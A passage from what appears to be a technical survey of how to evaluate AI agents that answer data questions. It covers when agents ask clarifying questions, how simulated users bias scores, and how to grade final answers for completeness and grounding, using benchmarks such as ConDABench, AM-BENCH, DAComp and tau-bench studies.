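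Coverage is the share of answered dialogues in which the agent resolved every point before answering. The redundant-question rate is the share of dialogues in which it asked at least one more question after resolving them all. If the sales agent asked about the year and returns in a single message, it would have full coverage and no redundant questions. The reward that Zhao, Fang and Cheng used to train their own models even favours combining questions in this way. A question that covers every missing point gets a reward of 1.0, and one that covers only some gets 0.8.

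The redundant-question rate misses unnecessary questions that the agent asks before it has resolved every missing detail, though. If the agent asked about the chart's colour before it asked about the year and returns, the colour question wouldn't count as redundant. An agent that never resolves everything can't have a redundant question. On the dialogues with missing details, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a redundant-question rate of 0% but coverage of only 12.4%, so the 0% is almost no evidence that it avoids unnecessary questions.

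Gemini still answered 56.7% of those dialogues correctly. It must have reached most of these correct answers without full coverage, so some of the "missing" details probably weren't needed, as in BIRD-INTERACT. In an audit of 50 of these dialogues, 12% of the lists of missing points fell short on objectivity, partly because some removed details didn't decide the answer. HiL-Bench's 5% limit is meant to exclude such tasks. More coverage also didn't always improve accuracy. Two models that Zhao, Fang and Cheng trained had coverage of 80.7% and 67.9%, but almost identical accuracy of about 62%. The model with more coverage asked redundant questions in 14.1% of dialogues, compared with 3.0% for the other.

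Coverage is also harder to judge than correctness. When three model graders scored the same 50 dialogues, each pair agreed 96–98% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, but only 60–80% of the time on which points the agent had dealt with at intermediate turns.

Rules about when the agent may ask can change the results even more than the choice of grader. In a stricter version of AskBench, the agent has two turns and may only ask questions in the first. Gemini's accuracy on the dialogues with false claims fell from 84% to 1%, because it answered in its first turn in 387 of 400 cases. Someone who makes a false claim may well be happy with an immediate correction and an answer, so these scores don't measure how well Gemini handles false claims. Zhao, Fang and Cheng describe the strict version as a stress test, not a model of normal conversation.

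### Rating the questions

*A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, Amazon, 2025) measures whether a question is easy to understand, which none of the measures above does. A model grader rated an agent's questions on scales from 1 to 5. The requests were about supply-chain data, such as "What is the forecast?" To be complete, that request needs a date and may also specify a product and a site. Over 200 dialogues, the agent's questions averaged 4.48 for relevance and 4.25 for clarity. Completeness, which loses a point for each thing the agent failed to clarify, averaged 4.15.

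The ratings are most useful when read alongside the transcripts. The agent arrived at the right request in 87% of dialogues. In some of the failures, it asked a good question but accepted a vague reply. When it asked which month the user meant, the simulated user answered "the upcoming summer month", and the agent moved on without finding out whether that was June, July or August. This failure would go undetected if a grader rated only the question, or if a metric counted a blocker as resolved once the agent had asked about it.

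There is little evidence that the ratings are accurate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the agent, the user and the grader. One of the researchers rated 50 dialogues for completeness, and the correlation with the model's ratings was 0.87. This means the researcher and the model mostly ranked the dialogues in a similar order, but the correlation could be just as high if the model always gave one point too many. The researchers did not compare the model's ratings for relevance or clarity with human ratings.

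### Ask, Assume or Unaware

A simpler method is to give each run a single label. For their study of deep research agents, Wen and colleagues used three:

- "Ask" means that the agent asks the user for clarification instead of answering.
- "Assume" means that it recognises the gap, states an assumption and answers.
- "Unaware" means that it answers without any sign of having noticed.

GPT-5.4 mini assigned the labels using the agent's written reasoning and final answer. On 192 responses that people had also labelled, its agreement with them was 0.92, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the results for two benchmarks after Wen and colleagues removed every type of detail they could from the requests.

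| Agent | Benchmark | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| DR Tulu | ResearchQA | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| DR Tulu | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | ResearchQA | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

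The labels show that DR Tulu noticed a gap in about half of the DeepResearch Bench requests but only an eighth of the ResearchQA requests. Scoring only whether it asked would make the two results look nearly the same. The label "unaware" may overstate the problem, though, because an agent can notice a gap without writing about it.

Stating an assumption did not improve the answers. In three of the four types of underspecified request, quality fell more in the Assume runs than in the Unaware runs. This doesn't mean that agents should hide their assumptions. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the more serious gaps, which would lower quality more whether or not the agent mentioned them. The graders also compared every answer with the original, complete request, so a wrong assumption lost points even if the agent stated it, as in BIRD-INTERACT and PrepBench.

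### Why a test needs clear requests

Every HiL-Bench task contains blockers, so an agent that always stopped to ask could do well there and still ask a manager needless questions about clear requests. To detect this, the evaluator has to include control tasks that the agent can complete without asking anything.

Suppose a test has 60 vague requests and 40 clear ones. One agent asks a question on 45 of the vague requests and 10 of the clear ones. Another agent asks every time. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) scores each run by whether the agent asked at all, which gives the first four rows of this table:

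| Measure | Selective agent | Agent that always asks |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of vague requests on which it asked | 45/60 = 75% | 60/60 = 100% |
| Precision: share of the runs with a question that needed one | 45/55 = 82% | 60/100 = 60% |
| F1 | 78% | 75% |
| Accuracy: share of all requests on which it made the right choice | 75/100 = 75% | 60/100 = 60% |
| Selectivity: recall minus the share of clear requests on which it asked | 75 − 25 = 50 points | 100 − 100 = 0 points |

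Without the 40 clear requests, the agent that always asks would score 100% on both precision and recall and look like the better of the two. Even with those requests included, the two agents' F1 scores are close. Accuracy distinguishes them better, but it depends on the mix of requests, so an agent that always asks would be 90% accurate if 90% of the requests were vague. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* uses selectivity, which is 0 both for an agent that always asks and for one that never asks, whatever the mix.

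Precision in this table is calculated over runs, while Ask-F1 precision is calculated over questions. An agent that asks one useful question and nine useless ones about a vague request gets full credit for that run in this table but has an Ask-F1 precision of 10%, so a thorough evaluation needs both measures.

Several studies have used IN3, a set of vague and clear instructions for agents. With the training method in *CLEAT* (2026), agents asked questions on 85.6% of the vague instructions and chose correctly whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed substantially in accuracy. Zhao, Fang and Cheng instead report the share of vague tasks on which the model asked and the share of clear tasks on which it answered directly. Their training raised the rate of asking on vague tasks from 65% to 94%, but the rate of direct answers on clear tasks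 fell from 100% to 62.5%. All their IN3 results are multiples of 1/17 for vague tasks and 1/8 for clear ones, so the drop may come from just three tasks out of eight. If so, there were too few clear tasks to measure this side effect reliably.

A good control set also includes requests that sound vague but that the agent can resolve by looking up the answer. If the company's glossary says that "last year" always means the fiscal year, the sales agent should read the glossary instead of asking the manager. *iPrefBench* (2026) applies this idea to agents that operate mobile phones, separating details the agent can find in the user's history from those only the user knows. The best agent asked about 44.3% of the details only the user knew, and between 60% and 77% of agents' questions were necessary. When the test added a separate phase for clarification, agents asked about more of the necessary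 details and completed more tasks, but a larger share of their questions was unnecessary. In PersonaCUABench, where users' requests left out some details, only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a missing requirement.

Elfeki and colleagues could add control tasks to HiL-Bench with little extra work. They already have a version of every task with all the answers supplied, which they use to check that the task is solvable. If they gave agents the ask tool in that version, they could count unnecessary questions, since nearly every question would be unnecessary. An evaluator could add a control for the sales request by also asking the agent, "How did sales net of returns in the northern region change between the last two fiscal years?"

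## Who answers the agent's questions during a test?

A sales manager can tell the agent which year she means because she asked the original question. In a test, a stand-in has to answer for her, and its replies have to fit the reference answer. Suppose the reference answer is a 10% rise, but the stand-in says "the calendar year", which gives a fall of 4.4%. The agent then fails even though it fetches the right rows for that year and calculates correctly. In *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis*, the paper that introduced *ConDABench*, Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2025) call this the primary challenge in testing such agents interactively.

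The possible stand-ins for the user differ in how they handle a question the evaluator didn't expect. Suppose the evaluator has prepared for questions about the year and the definition of sales, but the agent also asks how to treat the month with no data.

- A fixed list of answers, as in HiL-Bench, has no entry for the missing month, but every agent that asks about the year gets the same reply, which makes runs easy to compare.
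- In BIRD-INTERACT, a language model first maps the question to one of a few permitted actions. It can answer about a listed ambiguity, answer about another part of the reference query, or decline. If the reference query skips empty months, the agent can find that out.
- In ConDABench, a model reads the reference code and can answer any question that the code settles, including ones nobody foresaw. But it also has every choice in the analysis in front of it and may give away more than the agent asked for.
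- A real person may not know that the month is missing. People come closest to actual use, but they are slow, expensive and inconsistent. In Ask2Decide, they left out the fact that would correct a wrong plan far more often than an ordinary simulator did.
- With no responder at all, the evaluator can record that the agent asked, but has to estimate what it would have done with a reply.

### Recovering the code behind a published finding

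A stand-in for the user can only answer from reference code if that code exists. ConDABench, which Dutta and colleagues at Microsoft presented at a workshop in 2025, has 1,420 problems drawn from 338 articles. Most of the articles (283) come from TidyTuesday, a weekly project in which volunteers analyse a public dataset. The rest are 30 Kaggle notebooks and 25 scientific papers. Such articles report findings but rarely include the code that produced them, so the researchers used language models to reconstruct it.

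In their running example, an article reports that the ratings of low-budget horror films have almost no correlation with budget (−0.1259). One model turns this into a question and an answer. Neither the question nor the passage defines "low-budget". A second model receives the question and the data, but not the answer, and writes code. A reviewing model, which has the answer, compares it with the code's output. If the second model picks the wrong threshold, the reviewer might respond that the correlation is higher than expected and suggest trying another one. The two models continue until the output matches, which happens here at a threshold of $1,000,000. If they reach the maximum number of rounds without a match, the pipeline discards the question. It kept 1,420 of 2,398 questions.

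The reviewer can spoil this process by giving away part of the answer. Suppose the question asks for the average age in the department with the most staff, and the code wrongly selects psychology. If the feedback states that the largest department is history, the second model can write "history" into its code without finding the largest department. The reviewer therefore has to check its feedback for leaked answers before passing it on.

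Code that reproduces a finding may differ from the code the article's author used. A wrong threshold is unlikely to give −0.1259 by accident, but more than 600 of the problems are open-ended. One example is how the behaviour of new visitors to a website differs from that of returning ones. Several analyses could support the same answer to such a question, and the stand-in's replies will follow whichever one the models found. Human experts checked 275 of the problems and found that 92.73% needed no correction, leaving about 20 that did.

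### A stand-in that sees the code but not the answer

During the test, GPT-4o plays the user. It has the question, the data and the reference code, but not the reference answer. If the agent asks what "low-budget" means, GPT-4o looks in the code and replies that the limit is $1 million. It can also use the code to answer whether to drop or fill in missing values. Without the code, GPT-4o might give a limit of $5 million in one run and $500,000 in the next. Both are plausible, but an agent that used either one could get the wrong correlation.

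Withholding the answer stops the stand-in from revealing it, but the code still contains the threshold. If the stand-in mentioned the threshold unprompted, the test would no longer measure whether the agent asks. GPT-4o therefore first classifies each message from the agent as an answer, a request for clarification or a request for confirmation, and it supplies details only when the agent asks for them. If the agent gives a final answer, the conversation ends, even if the answer uses the wrong threshold.

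This rule keeps the test consistent but makes the simulated user less forgiving than many real users. If an agent told a real manager it was "counting films under $5 million as low-budget", the manager might well object and give the right limit. In ConDABench, an agent that states its assumption along with its answer gets no such correction.

GPT-4o also grades the final answer, which may be a number, a text or a chart. It agreed with human graders in 88.11% of cases. For the quality of the conversation, it rates six points on a three-point scale:

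| Counts in the agent's favour | Counts against the agent |
|---|---|
| It asked for clarification about the question, the data or its plan | It repeated questions or replies unnecessarily |
| It explained its steps | It ignored an instruction or did something the user had not asked for |
| It drew an insight or conclusion from the results | It wrote replies or ran calculations that the answer did not need |

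A statistical model fitted to human judgements then combines the six ratings into a single verdict of good or bad. Its F1 against human verdicts was 0.75, so the verdict on the conversation is less reliable than the grade for the answer. The rubric also gives an agent credit for asking for clarification, even if the request was already clear. The agent loses credit on another criterion only if the grader considers the question unnecessary.

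The published scores are from 2025 and are for models that have since been replaced. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 81% of answers correct, followed by o4-mini with 72%. On the 103 problems where the models had needed at least three rounds to reconstruct the code, o3 scored 54%.

Longer conversations did not reliably lead to better answers. o3 and o4-mini scored well in short conversations, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 did well in much longer ones, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had long conversations and low scores. Dutta and colleagues conclude that newer models were learning to do more with less interaction, not to collaborate better. But they compared different models, so the results can't show how much any one model would improve by asking more questions. o3 may have needed few questions because it chose sensible defaults, and Gemini 1.5 Pro may have talked for longer because it was stuck.

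Dutta and colleagues also measured how much the results depend on the test's own components. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and replaced the stand-in, the grader or both with Qwen3-32B, an open model:

| Stand-in for the user | Grader | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | GPT-4o | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o | Qwen3-32B | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | 68.7% |

The same agent's score rose by almost ten points. Changing the grader had a larger effect than changing the user, and Qwen agreed with human graders less often than GPT-4o did (82.27%). A company that compares scores from different versions of this test could easily mistake a more lenient grader for a better agent.

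### Simulated customers and real ones

Two studies from 2026 tested how closely simulated users resemble people. Both studied customer service rather than data analysis, using τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps customers of a shop or an airline. A language model normally plays the customer, following written instructions about what the customer wants. The benchmark mainly checks whether the database ends up in the right state.

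Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks. They then had 31 language models play the same customers, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. Their index of likeness runs from 0 to 100 and is the average of six scores:

- how similar the simulator's style is to people's, for example in politeness and length;
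- how much information it gives in each message;
- how it expresses uncertainty and seeks clarification;
- how it reacts when things go wrong;
- how closely the agent's success rate matches its success rate with people, across easier and harder tasks;
- how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 76.0 across six scores. Groups of people compared with one another in the same way scored 92.7. DeepSeek's weakest score was 45.1 for style, which probably matters little in a test of data analysis because the politeness of a request doesn't change the calculation.

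The amount of information a simulated user gives matters more. A typical customer might write that she needs help with a return and give only her first name, while a simulator supplies a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, leaving the agent nothing to ask. Zhou, Sun and colleagues describe this as an "easy mode" for agents. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%, but lower with four models trained specifically to imitate users. Those four models didn't behave more like people, so the researchers attribute the lower rate to the models' trouble following complex instructions.

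Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably more lifelike. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also tried rewriting GPT-5 mini's instructions to reflect what they had learned about real customers. In a small test with 50 tasks, some of its behavior became more human, but its overall likeness score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. On 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That 8.9-point difference is large enough to reorder a leaderboard if developers test their agents with different simulators.

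They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. To cover the full range of difficulty, they first ran every task five times with a simulated customer and picked three tasks at each success rate from 0% to 100% in steps of 20. The agent's average success rate on the 18 tasks was therefore 50% by design with the simulated customer, and it was 45.2% with American participants. The differences were larger at some success rates. Where the agent had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people, and where every simulated run had failed, it succeeded with 30.8%.

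Both studies found that simulated customers are too polite and make agents look better on many tasks. They differ on the hardest tasks, which according to Seshadri and colleagues look harder in simulation than they are with people. Chance may explain some of that difference. A task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so tasks chosen because they failed five times would probably do better in a repeat, even with the same simulator. Chance is a poor explanation for the moderately difficult tasks, because the average over all retail tasks was about 68%, and tasks that scored 60% should, if anything, rise in a repeat, not fall to 39%. The evidence that simulators raise agents' scores is therefore stronger than the evidence that they sometimes lower them.

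The size of the bias also depends on who the users are. The agent's success rate was 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly the average with simulated users, but 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 people in this age group spoke African American Vernacular English. Even for speakers of Standard American English, success rates at each level of difficulty differed from the simulated ones by 11.7 points on average, but these differences happened to cancel out in the overall rate.

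An agent can succeed less often with people because the users make more mistakes. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and judged who had caused each failure. The user alone was at fault in 62.2% of the human conversations and 40.0% of the simulated ones. The human participants were playing a role from a sheet of instructions, and some misread it or left part of it out. The sales manager can't misread her own wishes in this way, but she may answer in a hurry or not know what the database contains. We therefore can't tell from either study how much a simulated manager would inflate an analysis agent's score.

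The automatic check adds another source of error. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, people judged the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the check had marked as failed. They judged it a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those it had marked as passed.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues still recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with the agents and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. This would suit data analysis well, because evaluators need people only for the tasks in which the agent should ask a question.

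### When the simulated user invents an answer

In PersonaCUABench, the benchmark of agents that operate websites, a simulated user answers the agent's questions using the original task instruction and a profile of the person it plays. If the instruction doesn't settle the answer, the simulated user replies as that person plausibly would. Li, Cao and colleagues found that 78% of its replies added details not in the task, and 9% contradicted the task. Runs with a contradictory reply had an average completion score of 0.14 out of 1, compared with 0.29 for the other runs.

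In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four runs failed. When the agent received the original instruction and asked no questions, it passed. The sales agent would fail in the same way if its simulated user named a fiscal year that the database didn't cover.

An invented detail can be realistic, since real people also have preferences that no one has written down. But the checker still scores the run against the original instruction, so a new constraint is much more likely to lower the score than to raise it, however well the agent follows it.

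With this kind of user, four of the nine models scored higher in runs where they asked a question than in runs of the same task where they didn't, and the other five scored lower. The differences ranged from +0.16 for Kimi K3 to −0.50 for Grok 4.6, though the Grok figure comes from only five tasks. Agents also asked more often in tasks that were already hard, which biases this comparison against asking.

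In one experiment, Li, Cao and colleagues required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before it acted. On requests that the simulated users had written in their own words, its average score fell from 0.434 to 0.421, a change small enough to be due to chance. On 36 tasks that involved an action, such as booking or sending something, and included the complete original instruction, its score fell from 0.583 to 0.472 because five passes became failures and one failure became a pass. In all five new failures, the simulated user had added a constraint that was not in the instruction, such as a different year or a wish to confirm by message before hiring someone.

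In these five runs the problem was the simulated user's replies, though an evaluator who saw only the scores might blame the agent's questions. A simple remedy would be to let the simulated user say "I don't know" or "I have no preference" whenever the reference material doesn't settle the question. Real users often give such answers, and a good agent should be able to continue without more information.

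### When nobody replies

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids unreliable replies by not answering the agent's questions. Its 48 tasks come from two general agent benchmarks. Most involve files, software or office work, and eight involve processing data or writing reports. Each task has a complete version and six versions in which information about the goal, the context or the constraints is either ambiguous or missing. For example, one task asks for a sales report. The complete version names the authoritative source of the data, another mentions only "available task sources", and a third gives no guidance on sources or on how to submit the report.

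The researchers combined five models with four harnesses and ran every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeds if the agent completes the task and breaks none of the original constraints, including any that the request left out.

An agent that asks a sensible question and waits will fail, because no reply comes. To estimate what the question was worth, Huang and colleagues look at how the same model and harness did on the complete version of the task. The credited result of a run is

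J_clar = (1 − C) × J + C × F

Here C is 1 if the agent asked for information and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the average success of the three runs with the complete version. A run is scored F if the agent asked for information and J otherwise.

Suppose the sales agent succeeds in two of three runs when the manager specifies the fiscal year and net sales, so F is 2/3. It then makes three attempts at her original, vague request:

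| Run | What the agent does | Observed result | Credited result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks which year she means, gets no reply and stops | 0 | 2/3 |
| 2 | Assumes the fiscal year and net sales | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Assumes the calendar year and gross sales | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 33% | 56% |

The estimated gain from asking is 22 points. The credit can also lower a score. For example, if the agent in run 1 had asked, continued without a reply and guessed correctly, its score would have dropped from 1 to 2/3.

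The next table gives the averages over all models and harnesses. On the complete versions, agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs.

| Gap in the request | Runs with a question | Observed success | Credited success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
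| Ambiguous constraint | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraint | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Asking would have helped most when the goal was missing, which is also when agents asked most often. It would have helped little when constraints were missing. In those runs, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks but broke a constraint every time, partly because of how the test was designed. In a meeting-scheduling task, the version without the constraint invites the agent to use any readiness or validation material that looks useful, and the evaluator then fails the agent for opening it. An agent has little reason to ask about a rule when the request suggests there isn't one.

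The formula assumes that every question would have been answered with the complete request. But in run 1 of the sales example, the agent asked only about the year. If the manager answers only that question and the agent then picks net or gross sales at random, its chance of success is 1/3 instead of 2/3. The average becomes (1/3 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 44%, which halves the gain. The formula also leaves out anything that went wrong before the question. An agent that opened a forbidden file and then asked for clarification gets the same credit as one that asked first.

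To test how much the assumption matters, we can suppose that only a share r of the runs with a question get a full answer, while the rest keep their observed results. Credited success is then 12.5 + 24.1r percent for missing goals and 25.0 + 6.6r percent for ambiguous ones. Huang and colleagues found that credit for questions makes missing goals less harmful than ambiguous ones, but this holds only if r is above about 0.71. If half of the runs with a question get a full answer, success is about 25% for missing goals and 28% for ambiguous ones, so missing goals are still more harmful, as they are without any credit.

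Another result depends less on the assumption. Agents using the NullClaw harness asked a question in 26.6% of the runs with a gap, compared with 8.5–10.7% for the other three harnesses. NullClaw's observed success was 2.3 points lower than that of Codex, OpenAI's harness, but its credited success was 6.4 points higher. By the same calculation, NullClaw overtakes Codex once about 26% of the runs with a question get a full answer.

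## Is the final answer complete and grounded in the data?

The agent's final answer to the manager is correct if its figures match the reference answer, complete if it contains everything she needs, and grounded if its claims come from data that the agent fetched or computed during the run. An answer can pass any two of these tests and fail the third. In the table, the manager has already said that she means the fiscal year and net sales.

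| Answer | Correct? | Complete? | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Net sales rose 10% last fiscal year, from 4.0 million to 4.4 million." | Yes | No, it leaves out the missing month | Yes |
| The same, plus "One month's data are missing. The whole market grew by 6%." | Yes, for her sales | Yes | No, no tool returned the 6% |
| "Net sales fell 4.4% last calendar year, from 4.5 million to 4.3 million. One month's data are missing." | No | It has every element, but for the wrong year | Yes |

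The agent computed the 4.4% fall from the company's data, so the figure is grounded even though it doesn't match the reference answer of 10%. Tracing figures to their source would miss this error, so evaluators also need a reference answer. They still need the tracing because comparing the answer with 10% wouldn't show that the agent invented the market figure.

### Scoring completeness

An evaluator can score completeness with a list of required elements, much like the list of facts in MCP-Atlas, but give the elements different weights. The first answer in the table above has three of four:

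| Required element | Weight | Present? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10% rise | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Both yearly totals | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| The period and the definition of sales | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| The missing month | 2 | No | 0 |

With equal weights, the answer scores 3/4 = 75%. With the weights in the table, it scores 8/10 = 80%.

Both scores look generous given how much the missing month could change the result. Suppose the company lost that month's records, and its sales were average for the year. If the month is in the later year, the true total for that year is 4.4 × 12/11 = 4.8 million, and sales rose by 20%. If it is in the earlier year, the true total for that year is 4.0 × 12/11 = 4.36 million, and sales rose by only 0.8%. The manager can't interpret the 10% without knowing about the gap, so an evaluator could reasonably make this element mandatory. The answer would then score 0 instead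 of 80%. A milder rule might cap its score at 50%.

The evaluator must also decide whether a wrong figure counts as present. If wrong figures count, the answer about the calendar year scores 100%. Otherwise, it gets credit only for the missing month and scores 2/10 = 20%, but the completeness score then partly measures correctness.

Scoring completeness favours long answers, because an agent that writes more has more chances to include a required element and loses nothing for extra claims. Evaluators who score completeness should therefore also check whether the data support each claim.

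### DAComp: rubrics for open-ended reports

A list of required elements is harder to write when analysts could reasonably use different methods. For example, if a customer orders goods in one fiscal year and returns them in the next, one analyst might subtract the return from the first year's total and another from the second year's.

*DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses separate scoring criteria for each valid method of analysis. Of its 210 tasks, 110 involve building data systems and 100 are open-ended analyses. To create the rubric for each analysis task, experts split the question into requirements and sub-requirements, list the valid methods for each sub-requirement, and write scoring items for each method. The average analysis task has 5.7 sub-requirements, 12.7 methods and 22.4 items. The model grader chooses the method closest to the one in the agent's report and applies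 only that method's items.

One task asks for a comparison of four sales regions across three types of customer, including how far each region has penetrated each market. An agent may measure penetration by sales or by number of orders. If it uses sales, it earns one point for defining and calculating the measure, two for matching reference figures such as 29.72% for consumers in the West, and one for drawing at least three valid conclusions. Lei and colleagues checked for overlooked methods by sampling reports from five models, and their lists of methods covered every approach in those reports.

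The rubric measures completeness, accuracy and insightfulness. Accuracy items make up 66% of it and completeness items 14%. Leaving something out affects more than that 14% of the score, because an agent that skips a region also misses the accuracy points for that region's figures.

For readability, analytical depth and visualisation, the grader compares the report with five baseline reports that Lei and colleagues put together from the output of several models. The score is the number of baselines the report beats minus the number it loses to, divided by five, with a minimum of 0. A report that beats three, equals one and loses to one scores (3 − 1)/5 = 40%. One that beats two and loses to two scores 0, the same as a report that loses to all five. The rubric makes up 60% of the final score and the comparisons 40%.

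GPT-5 did best in the original test, with 50.8 out of 100. Kimi K2 followed with 41.9, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 34.7. About 59% of failures came from running code and calculating, with the rest split almost evenly between planning and interpretation. Scores have since risen a great deal. Wang, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Charts as Epistemic Actions for Experience-Driven Agentic Data Analysis*, tested newer models with a simple harness of their own:

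| Dimension | GPT-5 (2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 64 | 72 | 84 |
| Accuracy | 44 | 58 | 68 |
| Insightfulness | 57 | 72 | 82 |
| Readability | 44 | 95 | 98 |
| Analytical depth | 77 | 93 | 94 |
| Visualisation | 27 | 62 | 76 |
| Overall | 51 | 73 | 82 |

Readability scores are almost at their maximum, probably because new models easily beat the baseline reports from 2025, so these scores no longer separate the best agents. Accuracy scores still do. Accuracy is the lowest of DeepSeek's six scores, so a reader who judged these reports by their readability would trust them too much.

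The overall score can also hide what an agent is bad at. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 54, largely because its visualisation score was 8. When Wang and colleagues gave it written advice on when to draw charts and how to check its analysis, its visualisation score rose to 28 and its overall score to 60, while accuracy rose from 47 to 51.

### Tracing each claim to its source

DAComp's accuracy items cover the figures that its experts expected. An agent can add others, such as the 6% market growth in the sales example, so a grounding check has to start from the answer instead of from a list of criteria. It has four steps:

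1. Split the answer into separate claims.
2. For each claim, find the tool result or calculation that should support it.
3. Recompute the figure from that result.
4. Flag every claim that has no support or that the recomputation contradicts.

Suppose the sales agent's answer makes five claims:

| Claim | Evidence in the trajectory | Recomputation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net sales went from 4.0 to 4.4 million | Monthly totals from `query_database` | The months add up to both totals | Supported |
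| They rose by 10% | Output of `run_python` | (4.4 − 4.0) / 4.0 = 10% | Supported |
| Returns fell by 17% | Returns of 0.6 and 0.5 million from the query | (0.5 − 0.6) / 0.6 = −17% | Supported |
| The whole market grew by 6% | None | Impossible | Unsupported |
| New customers caused the rise | None | Impossible | Unsupported |

Three of the five claims have support, so the grounding score is 60%. The agent never calculated the fall in returns with a tool, but the figure follows from data it fetched. A check that only searched the tool results for "17%" would wrongly flag it as unsupported. The same search could pass an invented figure, since a number like 10 probably appears somewhere in the results by chance. The evaluator also has to check that the region, period and unit match.

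The fifth claim needs more than a matching number. Even if a query showed that the company had gained customers, the evaluator would still have to judge whether that explains the rise. Some general knowledge, such as the fact that a fiscal year may start in any month, needs no evidence from the run, but the evaluator should decide in advance which kinds to allow.

A full trajectory can contain hundreds of tool results, and a grader may miss the one that matters. *π-BENCH* (2026), which tests personal assistants on 100 tasks in areas such as law, pharmacy and finance, therefore shows the grader only the tool calls and results relevant to the criterion it is judging. Experts select these records when they create the task. For the sales agent, a grader judging whether the answer mentions the missing month would see the monthly totals but not the list of tables.

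This makes the grader's work easier to check, but it works only for criteria that the experts wrote in advance, because they can't select evidence for a claim they didn't expect. In a grounding check, a program or a second model would have to read the answer first and then search the trajectory for evidence.

*π-BENCH* checks exact facts with short programs instead of a model grader. In a shopping task, for example, the agent may say that it ordered two of the right product. The program finds the order number in the purchase result, looks for a later call in which the agent opened that order, and checks the product and quantity there. A program could similarly check a data analysis by rerunning the query behind each figure.

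The evaluator should also check whether the answer ignores any evidence. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) describes runs in which the right value appeared in a tool's output but the agent submitted a wrong answer. A grader that looked only for supporting evidence might find some for the wrong value and miss the evidence against it.

An answer that passes every step can still come from a bad analysis, such as one with data leakage. According to *Evals for Data Agents*, agents in the Data Agent Benchmark often kept to their original plan after the data contradicted it. An agent that does this can answer the wrong question even if all its figures are traceable.

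### Separate scores for energy analysts

*How Do Tool-Augmented LLM Agents Perform on Real-World Energy Analytics Tasks?* (Akinpelu, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) scores accuracy, approach and sources separately and doesn't combine them. Its 243 tasks cover the US electricity market. In one, the agent has to find the average weekday and weekend prices in Texas in the summer of 2023, and in another, how much a battery project can cost if its owner wants a 13% return. The agent's tools include live market data, official filings, electricity tariffs and a program that calculates a battery's revenue.

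- **Accuracy** runs from 0 to 1. For a purely numerical answer, the grader checks whether the figure is within a set tolerance. For a mixed answer, a model extracts up to five attributes from the reference answer, such as a value, a name or a conclusion, and experts correct the list. The score is the share of these attributes that the agent's answer contains.
- **Approach** runs from 1 to 5. The grader compares the agent's steps with those an expert suggested.
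- **Sources** also run from 1 to 5. The grader judges whether the answer names suitable sources.

The tolerance can be generous, such as 10% of the correct value. For the sales question, that would accept an answer of 9.1%, even though this figure comes from dividing by the wrong year's total.

Three models from different companies grade every answer, and the final score is the median. If they give 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2 for accuracy, the score is 0.8, while the average would be 0.67. The median limits the effect of one outlying grade, but it doesn't help when two graders make the same mistake.

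| Model | Accuracy | Approach (1–5) | Sources (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 3.74 | 2.77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% | 3.69 | 4.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 3.94 | 2.72 |
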